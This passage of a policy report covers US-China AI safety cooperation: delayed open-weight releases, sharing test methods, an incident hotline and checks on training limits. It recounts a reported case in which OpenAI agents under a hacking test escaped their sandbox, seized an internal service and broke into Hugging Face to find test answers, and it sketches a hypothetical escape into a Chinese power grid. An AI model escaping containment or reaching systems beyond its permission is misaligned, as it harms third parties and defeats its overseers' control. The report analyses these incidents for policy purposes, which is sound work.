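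The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They probably did Moonshot little harm. The company reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Labs may be much less willing to limit a skill that paying customers want.

Moonshot says it does not want open models to advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still weaker at hacking than closed models released at least three months earlier. The company also argues that defenders could use an open model to check old software that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's rule against advancing the frontier still lets open models become as dangerous as closed ones after a short wait. Outsiders can test the released weights, but they would need the version that Moonshot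 kept to check what the cuts achieved.

One company's restraint also does little if its competitors do not follow. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test, so an attacker could download that instead. If the figures are right, Moonshot did avoid releasing an even stronger hacking tool. Voluntary limits can slow the spread of dangerous skills a little, but competitors would need a common rule before any of them could safely give up much more.

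### Three possible agreements

The mildest shared rule would be to test models before their weights are released. Something close to this happened with K3 without any agreement. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July, the British and American testers published their results on 23 July, and the weights were due by 27 July. The testers had time for only a preliminary study, and Moonshot was not obliged to wait for it. An agreement could give testers several weeks and have them examine the model without its safeguards.

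Both governments would get some warning of what was about to be released, and countries that depend on open models would still get most of them. Small labs would lose because thorough tests cost money, and Roytburg notes that large, well-funded companies can most easily meet extensive testing requirements. Chinese labs would also fear that American testers might delay a Chinese competitor's release, so each country would probably test its own models. The most important question would be what happens when a model fails its tests. Bessent's November proposal to share test practices included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

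A stricter agreement would keep a model's weights closed if its dangerous abilities passed a set threshold. This would do the most to keep the worst tools from criminals, and would also protect the closed American labs from cheap competition. Chinese labs would lose their main way of winning users abroad, and governments that want independence from foreign suppliers would have to use weaker models. The agreement would also hinder Bessent's plan for more American open models.

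Much would depend on whether the threshold moved. A fixed threshold, such as a certain score on a hacking test, would block more and more models as the technology improved, and Beijing would probably see it as a way to end open Chinese AI. A threshold like DeepSeek's, tied to the best closed models, would be easier for China to accept because it would restrict few Chinese models as long as they trail. But it would rise whenever an American company released a better model, even if the world had become no better at defending itself.

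Under delayed release, developers could offer a model through their own service immediately but would have to hold back the weights for a fixed period. Moonshot waited twelve days before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, and an agreement might require three or six months. Software companies could use the new model during that time to find and fix flaws. Users in poorer countries would get the same weights, but later.

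Delaying the release of weights would mainly burden Chinese labs. If K3.1 Pro's weights had come out three months after the model, downloadable AI would have been about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. For those three months, Moonshot would also have had to serve all its users itself, with the few chips it has. China might want something in return, such as easier access to chips, which Washington has so far refused to discuss.

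Delayed release still looks like the easiest of these agreements to reach, because it does not permanently ban anything and everyone can see when a company publishes its weights. Both governments could also use the waiting period for tests. A delay would help most against cyberattacks, since engineers can repair software in a few months. Defences against a new biological weapon could take much longer to develop, so a delay without a threshold would mostly postpone that danger.

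## Sharing safety research and test methods with a rival

Testing models before release, or during a delay, would work better if American and Chinese testers could learn from each other, but a good test may need to be kept secret. Suppose a government laboratory is testing whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its specialists write questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail, and a marking guide with the answers. A rival who read the test would learn how much the specialists know about such weapons, and a terrorist could use the marking guide as a manual. The model's score is sensitive too. A rival who saw a high score would learn that the model is worth stealing, and might conclude from a low one that its owner has fallen behind.

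Sharing a test for political bias or invented facts carries little of this danger. Whether two rivals can cooperate safely therefore depends on what they share.

### Which research is safer to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weigh four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them better behaved but also more useful.
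- The rival may gain more than the country that shares. The leading country has most to fear from this.
- The work may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate the danger of AI hacking to a country's networks may need to know where those networks are weak.
- A partner may abuse its access, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They consider these risks for four kinds of work. Verification research is the search for ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written rules and good practices. Infrastructure is shared software and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

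| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of secrets | Abuse of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if checks cover only facts both sides know | Possible, for example when inspectors visit a data centre | Hidden flaws could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Low if the rules stay general | No direct access, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
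| Infrastructure | Possible, since the same tools serve other research | Limited, because partners can see how it is used | Possible if it builds on national systems | Serious, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible, through tricks that bring out a model's best performance | High for hacking, low for bias | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, although they do not advise against cooperating on the other two. Their ranking is a reasoned judgement by 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might see the risks differently. They did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. Protocols are safe largely because they record what both sides already know, so two countries could agree that developers should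 test for biological risks without either country getting better at testing.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident or in the wrong hands. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

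Methods for keeping an AI model under control may be the closest equivalent. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he also suggested two other topics: models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and the design of sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run dangerous models. Developers in both countries need this knowledge, and a model that escaped would probably harm its own developer first.

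James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations require. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines, which are much the same as the protocols Bucknall and colleagues favour.

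Applied to particular items, the four risks suggest a division like this one:

| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and published safety rules | Safe | The other side can already read them |
| General test methods, such as how to check that a model has not seen the questions in training | Safe | They make results more reliable without revealing what any model can do |
| Public testing software, such as Britain's Inspect | Safe | Anyone can already inspect and use it |
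| Tests for bias or false information | Safe | They need no knowledge of weapons or networks |
| Sandbox design and ways to spot a model that recognises a test | With care | Both sides need the principles, but a lab's exact design could help an intruder |
| Security standards for model weights | With care | General rules help everyone, but each lab must hide its own defences |
| Test results for a released model | With care | The rival can often run its own tests, but criminals may learn which safeguards are weak |
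| Joint tests of a model | With care | A partner could copy or tamper with the systems it uses |
| Questions and answers from weapons tests | Not shareable | They could teach someone to build the weapon |
| Techniques for getting a model's best performance on dangerous tasks | Not shareable | The rival could use them to make its own models more dangerous |
| An unreleased model's hacking results | Not shareable | They reveal a capability that its government may want to use |

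Some of these judgments would change with time. Test results for an unreleased model become much less sensitive once customers can use the model, and a government could share a technique after someone else has published it.

### The promised exchange on testing

In his November speech, Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing practices. China has not publicly agreed to one, but Chinese media have covered the idea favorably. China Daily, a state newspaper, described safety testing as one of the practical places to start. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

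The obvious American body for the exchange is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, which examined Kimi K3 in July. The same department runs the chip controls, which will count against CAISI in Beijing. CAISI may also know less than the National Security Agency (NSA). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models thoroughly. He reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But Chinese officials are unlikely to explain their methods to the NSA, and much of what the agency knows is classified.

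A likely Chinese counterpart is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. In 2024 it published voluntary safety commitments signed by 17 companies, and Bucknall and colleagues cite these commitments as an example of a safety framework. The academy and CAISI could compare such frameworks, but the academy could not promise what other Chinese agencies would do. China's internet regulator already reviews chatbots before their public release, but much of that review concerns political content, and American testers do not want to copy that part.

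AI companies know most about testing their own models, and rival companies have cooperated before. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Neither had to share an unreleased model. American and Chinese labs could try the same, but they would have unequal access. American testers can download the best Chinese models, while a Chinese lab that tested Claude would look as if it were using Claude's outputs to train its own model. Sharing only test methods would avoid this problem.

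Each side also has to worry about how the other will use its findings. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns of a cycle of reprisals that could undermine the dialogue. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned the model from internal use. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A lab that admits a fault to foreign testers may give them grounds for a ban. The Treasury would find it hard to promise that such an admission won't lead to one, because the officials who lead the AI talks also negotiate over trade.

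A first exchange could be useful even if each side described only its testing procedure: whether it tests models with their safeguards removed, how long the tests take, and who decides what happens when a model fails. The answers would show whether pre-release testing in either country ever stops a release, without revealing any weapons knowledge.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some former American officials think learning about the other side is a good reason to hold the talks. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, called dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". Bessent expressed the same aim more politely in September, when he called for transparency.

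American and Chinese delegates can learn from each other's questions and refusals as well as from prepared statements. A question about a particular danger suggests that the side asking has encountered it, and a refusal to discuss something may suggest that it is important. The safest response is to send diplomats who know no technical secrets and have them read from approved notes, but those diplomats cannot compare tests.

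Better information could also calm both governments. If American officials learned that Chinese labs took loss of control seriously, they would have less reason to expect a reckless race. But a country gains from appearing careful whether or not it is, so published research and tests of released models are more persuasive than a delegate's assurances.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, worries more about concessions than about secrets. According to Domino Theory, he thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter export controls. A Brookings commentary quotes him as saying that agreements should "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", and modest ones on American capabilities. That gives Chinese officials good reason to suspect that talks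 about test methods are the first step towards such constraints.

### What track II dialogues have achieved

Unofficial talks reduce some of these difficulties because the participants usually have fewer secrets to protect. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, told Brookings that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Experts can explore where policies might overlap, and their governments have "total deniability" if an idea proves unwelcome. The experts can also hold long discussions and carry out studies that serving officials don't have time for.

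One modest product is a glossary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed six terms, including "autonomy" and "autonomous weapons systems". Brookings reported that they compared definitions each government had already published, rather than trying to agree on shared ones. The comparison revealed no secrets, but it could keep officials from signing a sentence that means different things in Washington and Beijing. The later dispute over "super intelligence" suggests that the problem is real.

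Track II may also have helped bring about the official talks. A speaker quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) said AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit without such dialogues, because officials needed help with such a complicated subject. That is plausible but hard to prove, since governments everywhere were already thinking about AI by then.

Despite the unofficial talks, the official ones were poorly prepared. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the 2024 Geneva meeting "shambolic" and wants diplomats to settle the agenda before the next one. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, said at the October event that official dialogue matters because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage. Experts can draft a testing exchange, but they cannot grant access to a government laboratory or require a company to take part.

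### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet payments and messages private. They found these while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Chinese banks and ministries may well depend on the same cryptography, so a rival would badly want the details, for defence as well as attack.

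VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. The public learned of it only on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Three days later the two companies, which had consulted officials on what to disclose and when, confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Their statement mentions no other government, so Beijing may have learned of the problem from the public announcement.

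The official warnings were confusing. In their joint notice the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA wrote separately the same day of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because military secrets may have to stay secret for decades. An attack that is still years away therefore already matters to the NSA, while a shopper's card payment is safe for now. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm the public.

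The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research some weeks earlier, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Any further work was to go to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. That need not contradict the earlier reports, because a pause in one narrow field would barely slow AI as a whole.

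Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a pause the day before the companies' announcement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and careful disclosure of dangerous findings, but distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser argued that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause would not keep adversaries from making them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

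The disclosure supports her, since two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. The NSA's fear of theft is also reasonable, since research that hasn't been done can't be stolen. The choice depends on how much time a pause would gain. The best Chinese models trail by months, while replacing the cryptography in a large organisation can take years. A pause would probably stop being useful long before the repairs were finished, and defenders would meanwhile know less about what to repair. Restricting access to the findings, as both companies have done, protects against theft with less harm to defenders.

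Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without endangering anyone. In December people were still relying on the affected cryptography, and the companies shared only the remedy, advising everyone to move to the American government's post-quantum standards. These standards rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. Chinese organisations can read that advice too, but to follow it they would have to trust standards chosen by an American agency, on the word of two American companies that will not show their evidence.

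## Warning a rival about an AI incident

American labs told Washington first about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, and Beijing may have learned of them from the news. The incident channel is supposed to let the two governments warn each other directly, but neither has published a design for it. It might have to handle events like the one in July 2026, when some 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company.

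### The Hugging Face breach

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it was measuring how well its models, mainly an unreleased research prototype, could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. Agents built on the models got out through flaws in a service that supplied them with software. They then looked for answers to their test problems and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have them.

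- 27 June: A monitoring tool picked up agents probing OpenAI's research network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- 5 July: After another alarm, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the software service and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
- 8 July: Agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code.
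- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 July: OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

Hugging Face knew about the attack before the company whose agents had carried it out. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It still could not tell which model the agents used, or even whether the model was open-weight or closed.

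The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Delangue could say this five days after announcing the attack because OpenAI had come forward. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, its investigators would have had much the same evidence but less reason to suspect an accident.

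### From incident to response

In September, each government published one sentence about the channel. Bessent added in his November speech that he expected a direct line for either country to promptly report serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The table compares these statements with the decisions that a working channel would require.

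| Step | What officials have published | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| An incident occurs | "AI incidents" (China), "SI incidents" (United States); "serious" ones involving a country's own models (Bessent) | How serious, and whether near misses, military systems and open-weight models count |
| Someone detects it | Nothing | Whether labs must watch for incidents and tell their government |
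| Someone decides to send a warning | Either country may send one (Bessent) | Which office decides, and how quickly |
| The sender writes a message | Nothing | The minimum it must contain |
| Someone receives it | The channel is "bilateral" | Which office, in which language, and whether anyone is there at night |
| The receiver responds | Nothing | Whether it must reply, and what it may do with the information |

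EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found the same gaps in mid-November. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Bessent's phrase about a country's own models fits closed models best. If a gang in a third country used an open-weight Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might know no more about it than anyone else. The threshold for a warning also matters. OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service in June, before they entered Hugging Face. Reporting every such failure would reveal much about a lab's security to a rival and bury urgent warnings among minor ones. A more practical rule might require a warning when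 a model enters systems in the other country without permission, or when its developer cannot stop it.

It is also unclear who would send the warning. The Treasury leads the talks but does not watch computer networks. The National Security Agency does, but Chinese officials would be reluctant to believe it. China's Ministry of State Security investigates foreign hacking and also spies on other countries. A sender would want some assurance that the receiver would use the information to repair systems, not to justify sanctions or find a new way to break in.

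### A hypothetical escape

Suppose an American lab is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills at 11 p.m. on a Friday, noon on Saturday in Beijing. Suppose also that the lab notices its mistake far sooner than OpenAI did.

- Hour 0: Agents escape from the sandbox and enter the network of a company that runs part of the power grid in a Chinese coastal province. They are looking for a file that would help them finish a test problem.
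- Hour 2: The grid company's engineers see an intruder collecting administrators' passwords from rented servers in four countries. They alert the Chinese authorities.
- Hour 5: An alarm goes off at the lab. The engineer on call sees that the agents have reached the internet and stops the test.
- Hour 9: The lab works out that one of the networks belongs to a Chinese power company. Its lawyers want more facts before anyone admits anything, but an executive calls Washington.
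- Hour 13: Officials from several departments argue over a draft. If American spies are already inside the same network, a warning will send Chinese engineers searching through it.
- Hour 16: Washington sends the warning. It is four on Sunday morning in Beijing, and the officer on duty has no authority to reply.
- Hour 22: A senior Chinese official answers and asks how the agents got in.

For fourteen hours, Chinese officials know that someone has entered the power grid and have no explanation. The intrusion looks like preparation for sabotage, which Washington accuses Volt Typhoon of doing in American networks. The activity stops suddenly at hour 5, but that is little comfort, because it would also stop if an intruder had planted something and left. If investigators trace the attack to the American lab before the warning arrives, they may conclude that Washington knew and kept quiet.

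But Washington may be silent because it does not know about the attack. OpenAI noticed its agents' activity six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. A Chinese official who assumed that American labs watch their agents closely could easily take Washington's silence as a sign of guilt. The victim's government should therefore be able to use the channel to ask the other country whether it recognises an attack. Even a reply that officials are checking with the labs would give both sides some time.

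Some incidents would leave too little time to warn a rival. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from the US and China worry that AI could disrupt the systems that control nuclear weapons, or begin a military cyberattack. Leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals for a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, a ban on interfering with nuclear systems, and human control over serious cyberattacks. In the fastest cases, the ban and human control would probably matter more than the hotline.

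### What a warning would reveal

The American message in the example would have to be detailed enough to help the grid company and convince Beijing, but Chinese intelligence would learn something from each detail.

| Detail | How it helps the receiver | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An American lab's agents did this by accident | Leaders have a reason not to retaliate | The lab has a model that can break into a power company |
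| When the agents got in and when the lab noticed | Engineers know which records to examine | How long agents can run before the lab's monitoring catches them |
| The internet addresses the agents used | The company can block them and look for other victims | How complete the lab's own records are |
| The flaw that let them into the grid company | The company can repair it | A way into other networks with the same software, including American ones |
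| How they escaped from the sandbox | Not much, unless Chinese labs have the same weakness | A weak point that could help someone steal the model's weights |

The opening message should include the first three details, because the receiver needs them to judge the danger and look for damage. The escape route could stay secret. The flaw in the grid company's software is the hardest case. The company needs to know about it at once, but American companies with the same software would want time to repair their own systems first. A compromise would be to tell the Chinese which program to disconnect and send the technical explanation later.

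Beijing would also have to consider whether the warning was true, because a government could attack deliberately and use the channel to call it an accident. No message could rule that out, but the sender could make its account more credible by listing every Chinese network the agents had entered. The list would include networks where nobody had noticed them, which a spy agency would be unlikely to reveal. After the July breach, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. All three are American, so Chinese officials might want other investigators.

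### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have had direct lines before, and the main problem has been getting someone to answer. Their presidents set up a telephone hotline in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington called the bombing a mistake caused by a wrong address, but many in China did not believe that. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards, which Lim and Kok cite as part of a "patchy track record". President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week.

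A similar problem arose in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, American diplomats could not get a senior Chinese official on the phone. The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

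The equipment worked well enough in these cases, but Chinese leaders may have needed time to agree on a position before any official could speak. Beijing also grants or withholds contact to show approval or anger. It suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed at Woodside more than a year later to resume them. Chinese officials have also argued that arrangements for avoiding accidents encourage American forces to take more risks near China. They could make the same argument about an AI channel if American labs seemed to treat the ability to send a warning as an excuse for carelessness.

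An AI warning would be more useful to the government receiving it than the calls in 1999 and 2001, which came after the damage was done, when Washington mostly wanted to explain itself or get its crew back. Even an angry government could use a message that lets its engineers protect a power grid. The warning would be easier to accept if a technical office could read and act on it while the leaders decided whether to reply.

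### The line to Moscow

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That line opened in 1963, a year after messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Despite its name, it was a pair of teleprinters. Written messages gave officials time to translate carefully, and nobody had to be available for a live call. Operators sent test messages around the clock to check that the line worked.

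The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were there to help the ship. Soviet commanders who saw the planes might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union had no rules on which events to report. In September 1971, the two governments set some in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war, and to make every effort to render the weapon harmless. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and interference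 with those systems, if they could lead to war. Either government could ask the other about an unexplained nuclear incident, and urgent messages would go over the hotline.

An AI agreement could copy most of this, including the right to ask about an incident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues in Lim and Kok that two countries need only recognise their shared vulnerabilities to set up a notification system, and don't have to build strategic trust first. Moscow and Washington signed the 1971 agreement while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, which supports his argument. Sun also wants named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, which would fill several of the gaps in the September texts.

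The comparison has limits, partly because governments owned the nuclear weapons and kept track of them, while private companies run most frontier models and may not notice when one escapes. Admitting a nuclear accident also revealed little about what a bomb could do, because both countries already knew. Even a government that knows about an accident may hide it. When the Chernobyl power station exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged it only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The 1971 agreement covered weapons, not power stations. The United States and China have since joined a convention, written in response to Chernobyl, that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders.

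### The missing companies

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily achievable, but he doubted that the two governments would use it effectively. He added that the plan left out private companies. That may be the bigger problem, because only OpenAI could have sent an early warning in July, and it did not yet know there was anything to report.

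Domestic law only partly fills this gap. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both laws, the reports go to state officials, who have no direct channel to Beijing. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or injury, so an escape like the one in July might not be reportable on that ground.

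Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require much faster reporting, but they apply mainly to the victims of cyber incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have at most an hour to report a serious incident. In the power grid example, Beijing could therefore learn of the attack almost at once, while California law might give the lab two weeks to report it. A channel between the governments would barely shorten that delay unless labs also had to tell Washington within hours.

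A foreign government may not learn of an AI incident for months, as another case shows. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to a November report in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Australia is an American ally, so secrecy between rivals cannot explain the delay. George Chen of The Asia Group, quoted in *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), thinks a US-China notification system could set a precedent for other countries.

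A lab may also keep quiet because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or a halt to its research. Promising lighter penalties to companies that report within hours would reduce some of that fear, although it could not excuse them from paying for the damage. China would need a similar rule, since a Chinese lab might be as afraid of its own regulators as of the Americans.

The two governments could start smaller. At Brookings in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including discussions of what is already public, China Daily reported. The Hugging Face breach would be a good first subject because both companies have published accounts of it. Officials could replay it with a Chinese company as the victim, send each other the messages they would have wanted to receive, and check whether anyone answers outside working hours.

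## Checking a limit without exposing secrets

A limit on AI training would require a government to let a rival monitor it for years, even if nothing ever went wrong, whereas an incident channel would require it to reveal a little information after something had gone wrong. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to show enough to prove that it is not cheating, but what it shows may also help the other side attack or outbuild it.

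One of their cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it did allow never convinced Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

### When no level of inspection works

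Coe and Vaynman model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Let t be the chance that monitoring catches the state if it cheats in a given period. Greater openness raises t. A deal has to meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is what the state expects to gain by cheating. G is how much better off it would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it. λ is the chance of getting the weapons within one period, k is their cost, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left-hand side is what the state risks losing. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The rival can withdraw that reward if the new weapons appear or if monitoring catches the cheating first. Because the left-hand side grows with t, there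 is a lowest level of openness, L, that deters cheating.

The security requirement is that the two states must not do better by abandoning the deal:

1 + δW(t) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(t) is what the monitoring state could expect from a war or an arms race, given everything its inspectors have learned. N is what the other state could expect once it had new weapons, and C is what it could expect if it shut the inspectors out but failed to get the weapons. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute over all periods, with the value in each period set to 1. If the alternatives to the deal are worth more than that in total, no division will satisfy both states. W(t) grows as inspectors learn more, so openness also has a highest safe level, H.

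A deal with inspections is possible only if L, the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, is no higher than H, the highest chance that inspections can reach without exposing dangerous secrets. Suppose a state would cheat unless it faced at least a 70 per cent chance of detection. If inspections that reach 50 per cent already show its rival where to strike, the state will refuse to go further and the rival will refuse to accept less than 70 per cent, so they can't agree. If inspectors could reach 80 per cent before learning anything so dangerous, any level from 70 to 80 per cent would satisfy both.

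Sometimes spies and satellites alone can provide enough information to check a limit. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as the United States and China can. But they assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Inspectors checking a limit on AI would face false alarms, because a group of chips that a company forgot to declare looks much like one that it hid.

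Inspections expose more sensitive information when the limited item is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which requires a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which could happen at many military bases. Counting new AI chips is more like checking the ban on production, since very few factories make them. Checking how the chips are used is more like checking the ban on bomb-making, because a training run can take place in the same data centre where customers' questions are answered, beside the model weights its owner most wants to protect from theft.

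### The arithmetic of a training limit

Several proposed AI treaties would cap the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train one model. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. The chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so the lab gets 40 per cent of their full speed. It trains for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

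10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which include a cap. The same training run would violate two of them.

| Proposed cap on one training run | Result for the example | Time for the same chips to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (one proposal) | About 31 times over | 3 days |
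| 10²⁵ operations (one proposal) | About 3 times over | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations (two proposals) | About 3 per cent of the cap | Nearly 8 years |

The two most permissive proposals require a licence above 10²⁵ operations, so the lab would still need one. To apply any of these rules, an inspector would need to know every number in the calculation, and also that the operations went into one model.

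| Quantity | Where an inspector could find it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory and sales records, visits | Moderate: it shows the size of the programme |
| Speed of each chip | Published specifications | Low, except for secret designs |
| Share of full speed achieved | Power meters, the lab's logs | High: it shows how good the lab's engineers are |
| Running time | Power meters, the lab's logs | Moderate: it suggests when a new model is due |
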